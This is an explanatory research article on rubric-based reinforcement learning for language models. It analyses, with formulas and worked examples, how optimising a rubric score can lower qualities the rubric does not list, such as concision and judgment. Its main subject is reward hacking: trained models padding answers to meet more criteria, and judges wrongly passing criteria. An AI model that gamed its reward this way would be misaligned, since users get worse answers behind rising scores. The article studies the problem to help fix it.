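# Does training on a rubric improve qualities the rubric does not list?

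## What a rubric reward scores and what it leaves out

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single right answer. Each training prompt comes with a rubric, usually written by another language model, that lists weighted criteria a good answer should meet. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to the prompt. A second model, the judge, checks each answer against each criterion, and the verdicts add up to one number, the rubric reward. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

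No rubric lists everything that makes an answer good. Readers also care whether the important point comes first and how much of the text is worth reading. Early results are mixed on what happens to unlisted qualities when training raises the score on the listed ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported gains on a multiple-choice science exam that involves no rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a medical model's rubric scores rose during training, but language-model judges that were shown no rubric mostly preferred the answers it gave before training.

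### Why exact checks were not enough

Rubrics are used to score qualities that exact rules cannot check, such as whether an essay is persuasive or whether medical advice suits the person who asked for it. Exact rules work when an answer can be verified. For the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded a mathematics answer when the final result matched the known solution, and a program when it passed a set of test cases. Such rules are hard to fool. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the trained score rises while the answers get worse at what the score is meant to measure.

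The older substitute is a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Gunjal and colleagues object that such models need many comparisons and tend to overfit surface features such as length and formatting. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, adds that a single preference label combines every aspect of quality, so a developer cannot specify which aspects should count. A rubric lists the aspects that count. On this view, an exact check is the smallest possible rubric, with one criterion of weight 1 and a matching rule instead of a judge.

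### From an answer to a number

In an invented example, someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets, and the rubric has five criteria. One sampled answer is three sentences long: ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and work against the tablets, paracetamol is usually the safer choice, and a pharmacist can check the particular tablet. Another is two pages long. It first defines the drug class, then covers the same three points and adds a reminder to drink enough water and unrequested advice on salt, sleep and home monitors.

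| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the risk | 3 | yes | yes |
| Offers an alternative | 2 | yes | yes |
| Says to ask a pharmacist | 1 | yes | yes |
| Defines the drug class | 1 | no | yes |
| Mentions hydration | 1 | no | yes |
| Reward | 8 available | 6/8 | 8/8 |

The long answer wins. Its padding cost nothing, because no criterion concerned padding.

The general formula is a normalised weighted sum. Write $s_i$ for the judge's verdict on criterion $i$ (1 if the criterion holds for the answer, 0 if not) and $w_i$ for its weight, which is negative when the criterion describes something to avoid. In the version that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

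$$R(x,y)=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

where the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Mahmoud and colleagues handle negative weights differently. In their version an answer earns the weight of every bad property it avoids:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i s_i+\sum_{i:\,w_i<0}|w_i|(1-s_i)}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

The choice of formula affects the score. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric had a sixth criterion, "tells the reader to stop the tablets", with weight −2. The short answer, which doesn't make this error, would score 6/8 under the first formula and 8/10 under the second. Making the error would lower its score by 0.25 under the first, to 4/8, and by 0.20 under the second, to 6/10. A blank page would score 0 under the first and 0.2 under the second, which gives credit for avoiding the error. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues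 instead phrase pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so that all weights are positive and a plain weighted average is enough.

All of these are additive, meaning the judge decides each criterion separately and the results are added up. A judge can also read the whole rubric and return one overall score.

Real rubrics look much like the invented one. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues, working from a reference answer for each question, and they average 7.5 criteria per question. One question in the set is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Two criteria, each with a weight of 5, cover using the right formula and clearly recommending about 150 mEq. Criteria with lower weights cover the reason for a partial correction, the steps of the calculation, the use of the patient's own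 figures and the interpretation of his base deficit. A pitfall with a weight of −1 concerns the risk of overcorrecting. No criterion covers the length of the answer or where in it the dose appears.

### From the number to the policy

The usual way of turning rewards into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers; Gunjal and colleagues use 16. Each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an *advantage*, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

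$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update then makes answers with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits the gain from a large probability shift in any single update. Many set-ups also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the starting model.

Suppose the four answers sampled for the ibuprofen prompt are the short answer (6/8), a rambling answer that makes the same three points (6/8), the two-page answer (8/8) and one that names the risk and the pharmacist but no alternative (4/8). The mean is 6/8, and the advantages are 0, 0, about +1.4 and about −1.4. The short answer and the rambling one get the same advantage because any difference in quality between two answers with equal verdicts is left out of the calculation, however obvious it would be to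 a reader.

The advantage also applies to the whole answer. *DeepSeekMath* describes the case of one reward per answer, in which every token (a word or piece of a word) receives the same normalised value. The update therefore doesn't distinguish the two sentences that earned the two extra points, one on the drug class and one on hydration, from the paragraph about home monitors, and it raises the probability of all three.

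### Presence, absence and the qualities no criterion checks

An answer meets a *presence-based* criterion by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and an *absence-based* criterion by avoiding something, such as an error or an invented claim. All five criteria in the ibuprofen table are presence-based. This is only a slight exaggeration, since Mahmoud and colleagues classed about nine-tenths of the rubric weight they analysed as presence-based. They plausibly suggest that a rubric writer can list the facts that should appear, but would find it much harder to list all the ways an answer can mislead, go off topic or run too long.

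Criteria that check for the absence of a flaw are also hard to write well. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, stayed at 37.2 percent. They suspect that machine-written pitfall criteria are too generic to help, because a good one has to anticipate how the particular model being trained will fail.

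*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the result in terms borrowed from search engines. A rubric reward measures *recall*, the share of the wanted content that the answer contains, but not *precision*, the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct. If six of the long answer's forty sentences supply all the wanted content, its recall is 100 percent and its precision is at most 15 percent, but the low precision does not reduce the reward.

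An unlisted quality is any aspect of a good answer that the training rubric has no criterion for. Four such qualities come up repeatedly.

Judgment means making the right decision for the person asking and giving each consideration its due weight. Someone who mentions kidney disease in passing while asking about ibuprofen needs an answer centered on that disease, and a reply that covers it in the ninth of twelve bullet points shows poor judgment even though it includes the fact. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that when rubric items have equal weights, correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care earns no more points than reminding them to stay hydrated, even though the decision takes far more clinical reasoning.

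Concision is saying the same thing in fewer words. A criterion that checks only whether an answer recommends paracetamol doesn't reward concision, because "Paracetamol is usually safer" meets it and so does a paragraph that surveys the history of pain relief before recommending paracetamol.

An insight is a true and useful observation that the user did not ask for and the rubric writer did not foresee. For example, if a user mentions taking ibuprofen for headaches nearly every day, a good answer might point out that frequent use of painkillers can itself cause headaches. A rubric written before anyone had seen that answer would probably give no credit for the observation.

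Appropriate omission means leaving out material that is true and even relevant because it would burden this reader more than it would help. It differs from concision, which means making a point in few words, because it concerns whether to make the point at all. For example, a full list of ibuprofen's rare side effects can be concise and still be the wrong thing to send to an anxious person with a simple question.

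Rubrics may be especially likely to miss proportion and emphasis, which depend on how the parts of an answer relate to one another and to the reader. Gunjal and colleagues ask that each criterion be self-contained so that a judge can assess it in isolation, which works well for facts but poorly for these qualities. A developer could add "the response is concise" to every rubric, but when Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed list of generic criteria like this, it produced a weaker model than prompt-specific rubrics did. They argue that this is because generic criteria miss what each prompt requires.

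Which qualities are unlisted also depends on who wrote the rubric. A different writer might have left out hydration and included "answers the question in the first sentence". In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) treat a rubric as a single estimate drawn from a wider range of criteria that could have applied to the prompt, and interpret exploiting a rubric as overfitting to that estimate.

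### Not listed, barely listed, or misjudged

When a trained model is wordy or tactless, the rubric may not have included concision or tact. Two other explanations could account for the same behavior, and they require different fixes.

The padded ibuprofen answer has a fault that the rubric does not cover at all. The medical rubrics that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines have no criterion against burying the decision under unrequested material or recommending a needless high-risk test. Even a perfect judge would not fix this, because it would have no criterion to apply to these faults.

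Sometimes a rubric lists a quality but gives it too little weight to change which answer scores higher. If the ibuprofen rubric gains a criterion "answers in under 100 words" with weight 1, the short answer rises to 7/9, but the padded one still scores 8/9. The two tie at weight 2, and the short answer wins only above that. This can easily happen with the numerical weights that Gunjal and colleagues assign by hand. An "Essential" criterion counts 1.0 and an "Optional" one 0.3, so a stylistic criterion labeled "Optional" counts for less than almost any factual one.

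The judge can also misapply a criterion that is in the rubric and has a decent weight. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted such errors into three recurring types, all of which could occur in the ibuprofen case. A judge may pass an answer that meets only half of a compound criterion, for instance by naming the risk but not the tablets it affects. It may credit something the answer never states, such as reading "ask about other options" as the offer of an alternative. Or it may accept the right topic in place of the right claim, so that "some medicines interact" counts as naming the risk.

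How often a judge wrongly passes a criterion depends heavily on the judge. On medical answers from a model that had not yet had any rubric training, GPT-4o-mini did so in 10.3 percent of its verdicts and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in 4.8 percent, measured against the majority vote of three frontier models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks a similar quantity during training, the "overclaim fraction", which is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and a stronger judge from another model family rejects. Both works use language models as the stricter standard, so these figures measure disagreement between models and only indirectly measure error. Judges can also misread style. Wolfe lists a bias towards longer answers among their known faults, and a concision criterion would be a poor defence against wordiness if the judge had that bias.

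A better judge corrects only the scores of criteria that were misjudged, and changing the weights helps only with listed criteria that were neglected. Rewarding a quality the rubric doesn't list requires adding a criterion or changing what the reward measures.

### What can happen to an unlisted quality

Over a training run, an unlisted quality can rise, stay the same, fall, or rise and then fall. In the ibuprofen case, concision rises if the policy, in learning to name the risk, drops the preamble that used to come before it. If long and short answers score the same on average, there is no particular reason for concision to change. It falls if extra paragraphs keep happening to meet more criteria. It could also rise while the policy gains points by answering the question directly, then fall once the only points left are for mentioning the drug class and hydration, which takes more words.

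An evaluation that compares only the starting and final models cannot detect that mixed course, because it will show a gain, a loss or no change depending on when training stopped. The four qualities also don't have to change together, since a paragraph that makes an answer less concise may also contain its only real insight.

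## Why training on listed criteria can raise or lower unlisted ones

Training makes whole answers more or less likely, so it can change qualities that the rubric doesn't score. Whether an unlisted quality rises or falls depends on which answers earn the points, and a little algebra makes this relationship exact.

### The covariance identity

Take a single prompt, and suppose for now that training only changes how often the policy gives each answer that the starting model could already give. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the starting probability of answer $y$ and $R(y)$ for its rubric reward. After training of strength $\beta$, the probability becomes

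$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{\beta R(y')}}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to 1. At $\beta=0$ the policy is the starting model, and as $\beta$ grows the policy concentrates its probability on the highest-scoring answers. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this form of policy because it is the exact optimum when training maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty. In that case $\beta$ is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty, so a weaker penalty means a larger $\beta$.

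Now let $q(y)$ measure how good answer $y$ is on some unlisted quality. Differentiating the logarithm of the formula gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\log\pi_\beta(y)=R(y)-\mathbb{E}_\beta[R]$$

so an answer gains probability, in proportion to what it already has, at a rate equal to the gap between its reward and the current average. Weighting by $q$ and summing over all answers gives the rate at which the average of $q$ changes:

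$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[q]=\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[q\,(R-\mathbb{E}_\beta[R])\big]=\operatorname{Cov}_\beta(q,R)$$

The unlisted quality $q$ rises while higher-scoring answers also tend to be better in $q$, and it falls when they tend to be worse. The change depends on the covariance under the current policy, which can differ from the covariance at the start of training. Replacing $q$ with $R$ turns the right-hand side into a variance, which cannot be negative. The average reward therefore never falls in this model, whatever happens to $q$, so a rising reward curve is no evidence that unlisted qualities are improving or declining.

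Since an additive rubric reward is a weighted sum of verdicts, the covariance also splits by criterion. With positive weights that add up to $W$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}_\beta(q,R)=\frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i\operatorname{Cov}_\beta(q,s_i)$$

In the ibuprofen rubric, naming the risk probably correlates with good judgment, and mentioning hydration probably correlates with padding. Once nearly every answer names the risk, that verdict hardly varies, so its covariance with anything else is close to zero, but the hydration term remains. The total can therefore change sign during a run even if the rubric stays the same.

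The identity holds for each prompt separately, and the overall change is the average of the within-prompt covariances. Pooling answers from many prompts can show a correlation that doesn't hold within prompts, because easy questions tend to get answers that are good in every respect. A developer who finds that score and insight correlate across a whole dataset therefore still doesn't know whether training will raise or lower insight.

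### A worked example

Suppose the starting model gives four kinds of answer to a prompt. The values of $R$ and $q$ are invented, and the last two columns follow from the formula.

| Answer | Starting probability | $R$ | $q$ | Probability at $\beta=2$ | Probability at $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apt and short | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Long list | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
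| Excellent | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |

As training gets stronger, the averages move like this:

| $\beta$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean $R$ | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Mean $q$ | 0.570 | 0.579 | 0.573 | 0.515 | 0.447 |
| $\operatorname{Cov}_\beta(q,R)$ | 0.017 | 0.001 | −0.012 | −0.020 | −0.008 |

The early rise in $q$ comes mostly from the poor answers, which have both the lowest rubric score and the lowest $q$, and which shrink from 20 to 13 percent of the total by $\beta=1$. After that, few poor answers remain, so further training mainly replaces apt short answers with long lists, and the covariance turns negative just past $\beta=1$. The excellent answer also becomes more common at first, but the long list scores 0.05 higher on the rubric. With enough training, the policy would give the long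 list every time, and $q$ would be 0.3.

### What reweighting leaves out

Real training can also produce answers that the starting model almost never gave. If the example included an answer with a perfect reward that the starting model gives once in a thousand tries, pure reweighting would raise it to only about 1.7 percent of answers at $\beta=10$. Gradient training may increase its share much faster, because an update made for one prompt changes the same network that answers every other prompt. If closing with a list of warning signs earns points on a thousand medical prompts, the trained model can begin to do it on prompts where the starting model never did.

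A policy might also learn good answers that are not in the table above. For example, it might add the missing facts to the apt short answer in one sentence, which would score well on both $R$ and $q$. The identity is best applied only to the next small step of training. Using it later in a run would require measuring $q$ and $R$ again on fresh samples.

GRPO also departs from the formula by dividing advantages by the spread of scores within each group. If four answers score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85, the last one gets an advantage of about +1.7, the same as if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. So when most answers already score well, small differences among them produce advantages as large as big differences did at the start of training. The small differences may be trivial, and some will be the judge's mistakes.

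### When listed and unlisted qualities improve together

The best reason to expect a positive covariance between listed and unlisted criteria is that the same skill often helps with both. A model that works out how ibuprofen affects blood pressure before answering is more likely to name the risk, which the rubric lists, and to notice that a patient's kidney disease changes the advice, which the rubric may not list.

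Suppose answers differ in two independent ways, in how much relevant knowledge $K$ they use and how much padding $P$ they contain. Both earn points, so $R=cK+dP$, while the unlisted quality gains from knowledge and suffers from padding, so $q=aK-bP$, with all four coefficients positive. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(q,R)=ac\operatorname{Var}(K)-bd\operatorname{Var}(P)$$

Training improves $q$ as long as differences in knowledge affect the score more than differences in padding do. This is probably the case early in training, when some sampled answers use the model's knowledge and others don't. Later, most answers use it, so $\operatorname{Var}(K)$ shrinks, and padding can become the main difference between high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

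In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the human version of this problem, in which an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills on the test.

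In their model the worker puts effort $t_1$ into the measured task and $t_2$ into the unmeasured one, at a personal cost $C(t_1,t_2)$. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the employer's gain from a little more of each, and write subscripts on $C$ for its derivatives. If the employer wants some effort on both tasks, the best bonus rate for the measured one is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\,(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

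where $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. The important term is $C_{12}$, which tells how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of effort on the other. When it is negative the tasks are complements: teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, a bonus for test scores improves both, and the bonus should be larger. When it is positive they are substitutes, and the bonus draws effort away from what the test doesn't cover. The formula can even recommend a negative bonus for something the employer wants.

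The sign of $C_{12}$ determines the direction of the effect for the worker, much as the sign of the covariance does for the policy, except that the signs are reversed. The reasons for the sign also differ. A policy doesn't get tired, and it can write another paragraph without penalty unless training limits or penalizes length. An update rule makes rewarded answers more likely, without a worker weighing pay against effort. (Risk aversion has no counterpart either, but Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their analysis doesn't depend on it.) These differences make the complementary case more plausible for a language model than for a teacher, at least for knowledge and reasoning, because stating one more correct fact need not leave less capacity for getting the decision right.

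### When they compete

An answer has limited room, and its reader has limited attention. Covering more points uses up both, so coverage competes almost by definition with concision, emphasis and appropriate omission. A cap on answer length makes it compete with other qualities too. If the answer must fit in 300 words and the rubric rewards twelve separate facts, there may be no room left to explain which facts matter.

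Holmstrom and Milgrom show that paying no bonus can be best. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the contractor cares only about the total time spent working, not how it is divided between speed and the unmeasured qualities, and that the job is worth nothing if the contractor neglects those qualities completely. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. A fixed wage works better because the contractor will do some work without a bonus and has no reason to favor speed.

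A starting model resembles that contractor on a fixed wage in that its earlier training leads it to write reasonably focused answers before it gets any rubric reward. The rest of the analogy is weaker, since a wordy but correct medical answer is still useful to a patient. The result is a better argument for keeping $\beta$ modest than for avoiding rubric training altogether.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalise the worry about substitution in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, and a machine optimises a score that depends on only $J$ of them. A shared constraint means that, past some point, raising one attribute requires lowering another. They prove that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly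 and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Ending at the minimum on one attribute is sometimes bad overall, and a further theorem gives the conditions. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Complete optimisation then makes the person's total utility arbitrarily low.

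Their illustration is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and the score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with invented values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16 and a score of 2. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement can bring all four attributes to 5, which raises the score to 10 and the total to 20. Shifting further raises the score to a maximum of about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero. The total is then also about 14.1, lower than at the start.

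Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete score helps near the starting point if the listed attributes have the highest value per unit of the shared resource and the machine wastes nothing. In the example, the listed attributes have the highest value per unit at the start, but no longer do at 5, 5, 5 and 5, where all four attributes are equally worth improving. This suggests that a rubric listing the qualities a starting model most badly lacks should help at first, then become a worse guide once the model has them.

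The theorem's assumptions fit rubric training only partly. The shared constraint is realistic for length and attention but doubtful for correctness. Starting models are also well short of whatever limit does exist, since some of their answers are bad in every respect and training can replace those without making any quality worse. Complete optimisation is the least realistic assumption, because developers stop runs early and often use a KL penalty. Minimum values differ a lot between qualities: a length cap stops an answer from growing forever, but nothing comparable limits the harm from a bad medical recommendation. The theorem also assumes one fixed list of criteria, whereas most rubrics differ from prompt to prompt, so a quality missing from one rubric may appear in another, and training on the second may protect it. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about where unlimited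 training leads than as a forecast for a run of a few hundred steps.

### How small the omissions would have to be

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law: optimising a measure tends to spoil it as a guide to the thing it was meant to track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, note that the usual attribution is to Goodhart (1975), and ask when an imperfect reward would be immune. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average true reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average reward under the imperfect measure, or proxy. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

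$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The main result is that, if every randomised policy is allowed, some such change always exists except in two uninteresting cases, where the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or where one of the two rewards is constant.

If the set of possible policies is finite, useful exceptions always exist, but the conditions for them are demanding. In one example, a robot can clean three rooms, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms can raise the proxy and lower the owner's value. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two. The intuition, according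 to Skalse and colleagues, is that omissions are safe as long as the omitted items together matter no more than any single listed item. The ibuprofen rubric fails this test badly, because it gives a point for mentioning hydration but omits judgment, concision and sensible emphasis, which few readers would give up for that mention.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It depends on whether a harmful improvement exists anywhere among the possible policies, and training may never go near it. They cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings but not in the other four. These were simulated environments with hand-made rewards, so the proportion shouldn't be applied to rubrics.

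*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a developer would want to know. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, and hacking as optimising the proxy so that the true reward ends up lower than it was at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. In the four-answer example, $R$ and $q$ have a correlation of about 0.21 at the start. If $q$ were the true reward, the policy at $\beta=5$ would count as hacking, since $q$ is 0.515 there, below its initial 0.570. The policy at $\beta=2$ would not, even though $q$ is already falling by then. The example shows that optimising $R$ can leave $q$ lower than it started even when the two have a modest positive correlation at the start.

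Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that even improved lists of criteria for open-ended work will omit too much. He was writing about university teachers who grade essays, projects and clinical consultations against criteria fixed in advance. Published lists for written work usually contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he had once collected more than 50 from such lists without finding them all, so any usable rubric leaves out most of them.

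A rubric leaves out some qualities because nobody thought to list them, and an assessor notices them only when a particular piece of work succeeds or fails because of them. Experienced assessors can recognise other qualities but can't define them. A rubric also misses interactions, where two features together make a work better or worse than either would suggest. Six criteria have 15 possible pairs and over 40 larger combinations. Sadler thinks adding criteria doesn't help, because dividing the work more finely makes it harder to recover what held it together.

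Sadler proposes a test of whether a set of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or create an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but still not very good. Reinforcement learning is close to an automated search for the second kind of work, since it tries many answers and reinforces the ones that score well. An incomplete rubric is therefore more serious in training than in grading, because a policy trained on it learns to write more of the essays it overrates, whereas a teacher using it only misgrades some essays.

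Sadler describes how teachers often notice that the criterion scores don't add up to the grade they believe a work deserves, and quietly adjust the scores until they do. A judge that checks one criterion at a time can't make this correction because it never forms an overall view of the work.

His case rests on conversations with academics and conceptual argument, not an experiment, and it applies to some language model prompts better than others. He excludes technical tasks where a few performance criteria fully define quality, and many prompts are closer to those tasks than to an essay. Someone writing a rubric for one prompt can also anticipate more than someone writing a list to cover every student's essay, but still has to write it before the answer exists.

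### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

The effect of a rubric's errors depends on which answers they misscore. In the four-answer example, the whole decline in mean $q$ occurs because the long list scores 0.05 higher than the excellent answer. Swapping those scores raises mean $q$ at $\beta=10$ from 0.447 to 0.576, and further training moves it towards 0.9. A much larger error among the lower-scoring answers has little effect at $\beta=10$. Giving the apt short answer the poor answer's score of 0.10, and the poor answer 0.40, lowers mean $q$ only from 0.447 to 0.437.

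Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy is some function $f$ of true quality that keeps the same even spread. In the notation used here, the average true quality after training is

$$\frac{\beta\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{\beta u}\,du}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of an answer whose proxy score is $u$. The factor $e^{\beta u}$ does the work. At $\beta=10$, an answer with a proxy score of 0.95 carries about 90 times the weight of one with a score of 0.5. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the ranking of only the best answers, results looked acceptable while the policy stayed close to the starting model and collapsed as it moved away. When they ranked just the top tenth correctly and misgraded the rest, the policy came close to the best achievable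 result after a moderate amount of drift.

The exact formula assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, which is not true of rubrics. A rubric can give different scores to equally good answers, and the same score to a crisp answer and a rambling one. Rubric scores also take only a few values, so many answers tie. The exponential weighting doesn't require scores that depend only on quality or scores without ties, so top-scoring answers still get the most emphasis even though the exact formula no longer holds.

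Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 prompts per dataset. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt. To produce the refined rubrics, it repeatedly took the two top-scoring answers from a pool written by strong models and revised the criteria to tell them apart. On one medical prompt, two good answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

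On the health prompts, training reward rose similarly with the initial rubrics and with rubrics refined using several strong and varied answers. But the policy's win rate against a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, peaked early with the initial rubrics and fell quickly after about 60 steps, while with the refined rubrics it didn't decline until after about 160. The reported win rates on those prompts were 10.8 percent before training, 21.7 percent with the initial rubrics and 34.4 percent with the refined ones. No people rated these answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so part of the gain could come from criteria that match its own preferences.

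The initial rubrics were least accurate on stronger answers, where accuracy matters most according to the theory. They agreed with the judge's choice on 66.2 percent of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3 percent of pairs of stronger ones, which refinement raised to just under 50 percent. These figures count ties as misses, so they don't distinguish ties from wrong rankings, which affect training differently. If the long list and the excellent answer in the example tied for the top score, unlimited training would leave them in their original proportions of two to one, with a mean $q$ of 0.5. If the long list ranked higher, the mean would end at 0.3.

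## How unlisted quality is tested

Calculating the covariance between a rubric reward and an unlisted quality requires measuring that quality. Researchers can measure it in four ways: criteria held out from training, comparisons of whole answers by judges who don't see the training rubric, ratings by human experts, and exams with fixed answers.

### Why new prompts are not enough

The usual test in machine learning is to score the trained model on held-out prompts. This detects memorisation of the training prompts, but not omissions that the new rubrics share with the old ones, and rubrics from the same writer under the same instructions probably share most of their omissions. For example, a policy that learned to pad answers about ibuprofen by defining the drug class and mentioning hydration would score just as well on a new question about antibiotics, because that rubric would also list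 facts to include and have no penalty for padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore treats this score as a measure of coverage only.

Having physicians write the test rubrics is of limited help. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify the criteria in HealthBench, which physicians wrote. Presence-based criteria carried 76 percent of the weight, compared with 90 percent in the team's machine-written training rubrics. *Position* (2026) classed only 150 of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark for clinicians' own use, as non-medical, a group that includes formatting and asking for missing context.

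Mahmoud and colleagues found one problem using HealthBench. When they trained with a weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell, although the training reward kept rising. When they used a stronger judge, the HealthBench score held up through the end of training, even though judges without a rubric preferred the starting model's answers.

### HealthBench and its consensus criteria

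HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the responses. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation among the qualities its health rubrics assess.

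HealthBench also has 34 *consensus criteria*, which recur across many conversations and cover seven themes: emergency referrals, context seeking, hedging, communication, global health, health data and complex responses. For example, they check whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trains its medical policies on rubrics from another dataset, then tests them on HealthBench. It measures coverage with the conversation-specific criteria and what it calls appropriateness with the consensus criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges the same policies both times, so if the two scores move in opposite directions, the likely reason is the difference in criteria. For comparisons across subjects, the paper instead uses four equally weighted general criteria. An answer should address the main request before anything supplementary, adapt to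 the user's stated circumstances, include only material that helps, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones.

Held-out criteria can still only measure qualities that somebody thought to list for the test, so they miss insights that no rubric writer foresaw. A held-out criterion may also be worded differently from the training criteria but cover the same subject. If a prompt's training rubric asks for a clear referral, then clarity about referrals isn't an unlisted quality for that prompt.

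The absolute scores mean little by themselves because they depend heavily on the judge. On the consensus criteria, the untrained Qwen3-4B model scores 78 with Doubao-lite as the judge, 54 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 34 with GPT-5.6-luna. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna rank eleven models in a similar order (rank correlation 0.84), so comparisons between models under one judge are much more reliable than any single score.

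### How well judges match experts on single criteria

Language models apply the held-out criteria, so the scores are only as reliable as their judgments. HealthBench includes physician labels that can be used to check those judgments. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) count 60,896 yes-or-no labels from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 pairs of an answer and a consensus criterion.

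The usual measure of agreement between the judge and the physicians is balanced F1, also called macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician also gave and the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. Balanced F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". The averaging matters because the physicians marked 77 percent of cases as met. A judge that marked every case as met would agree with them 77 percent of the time, but its balanced F1 would be only about 0.44.

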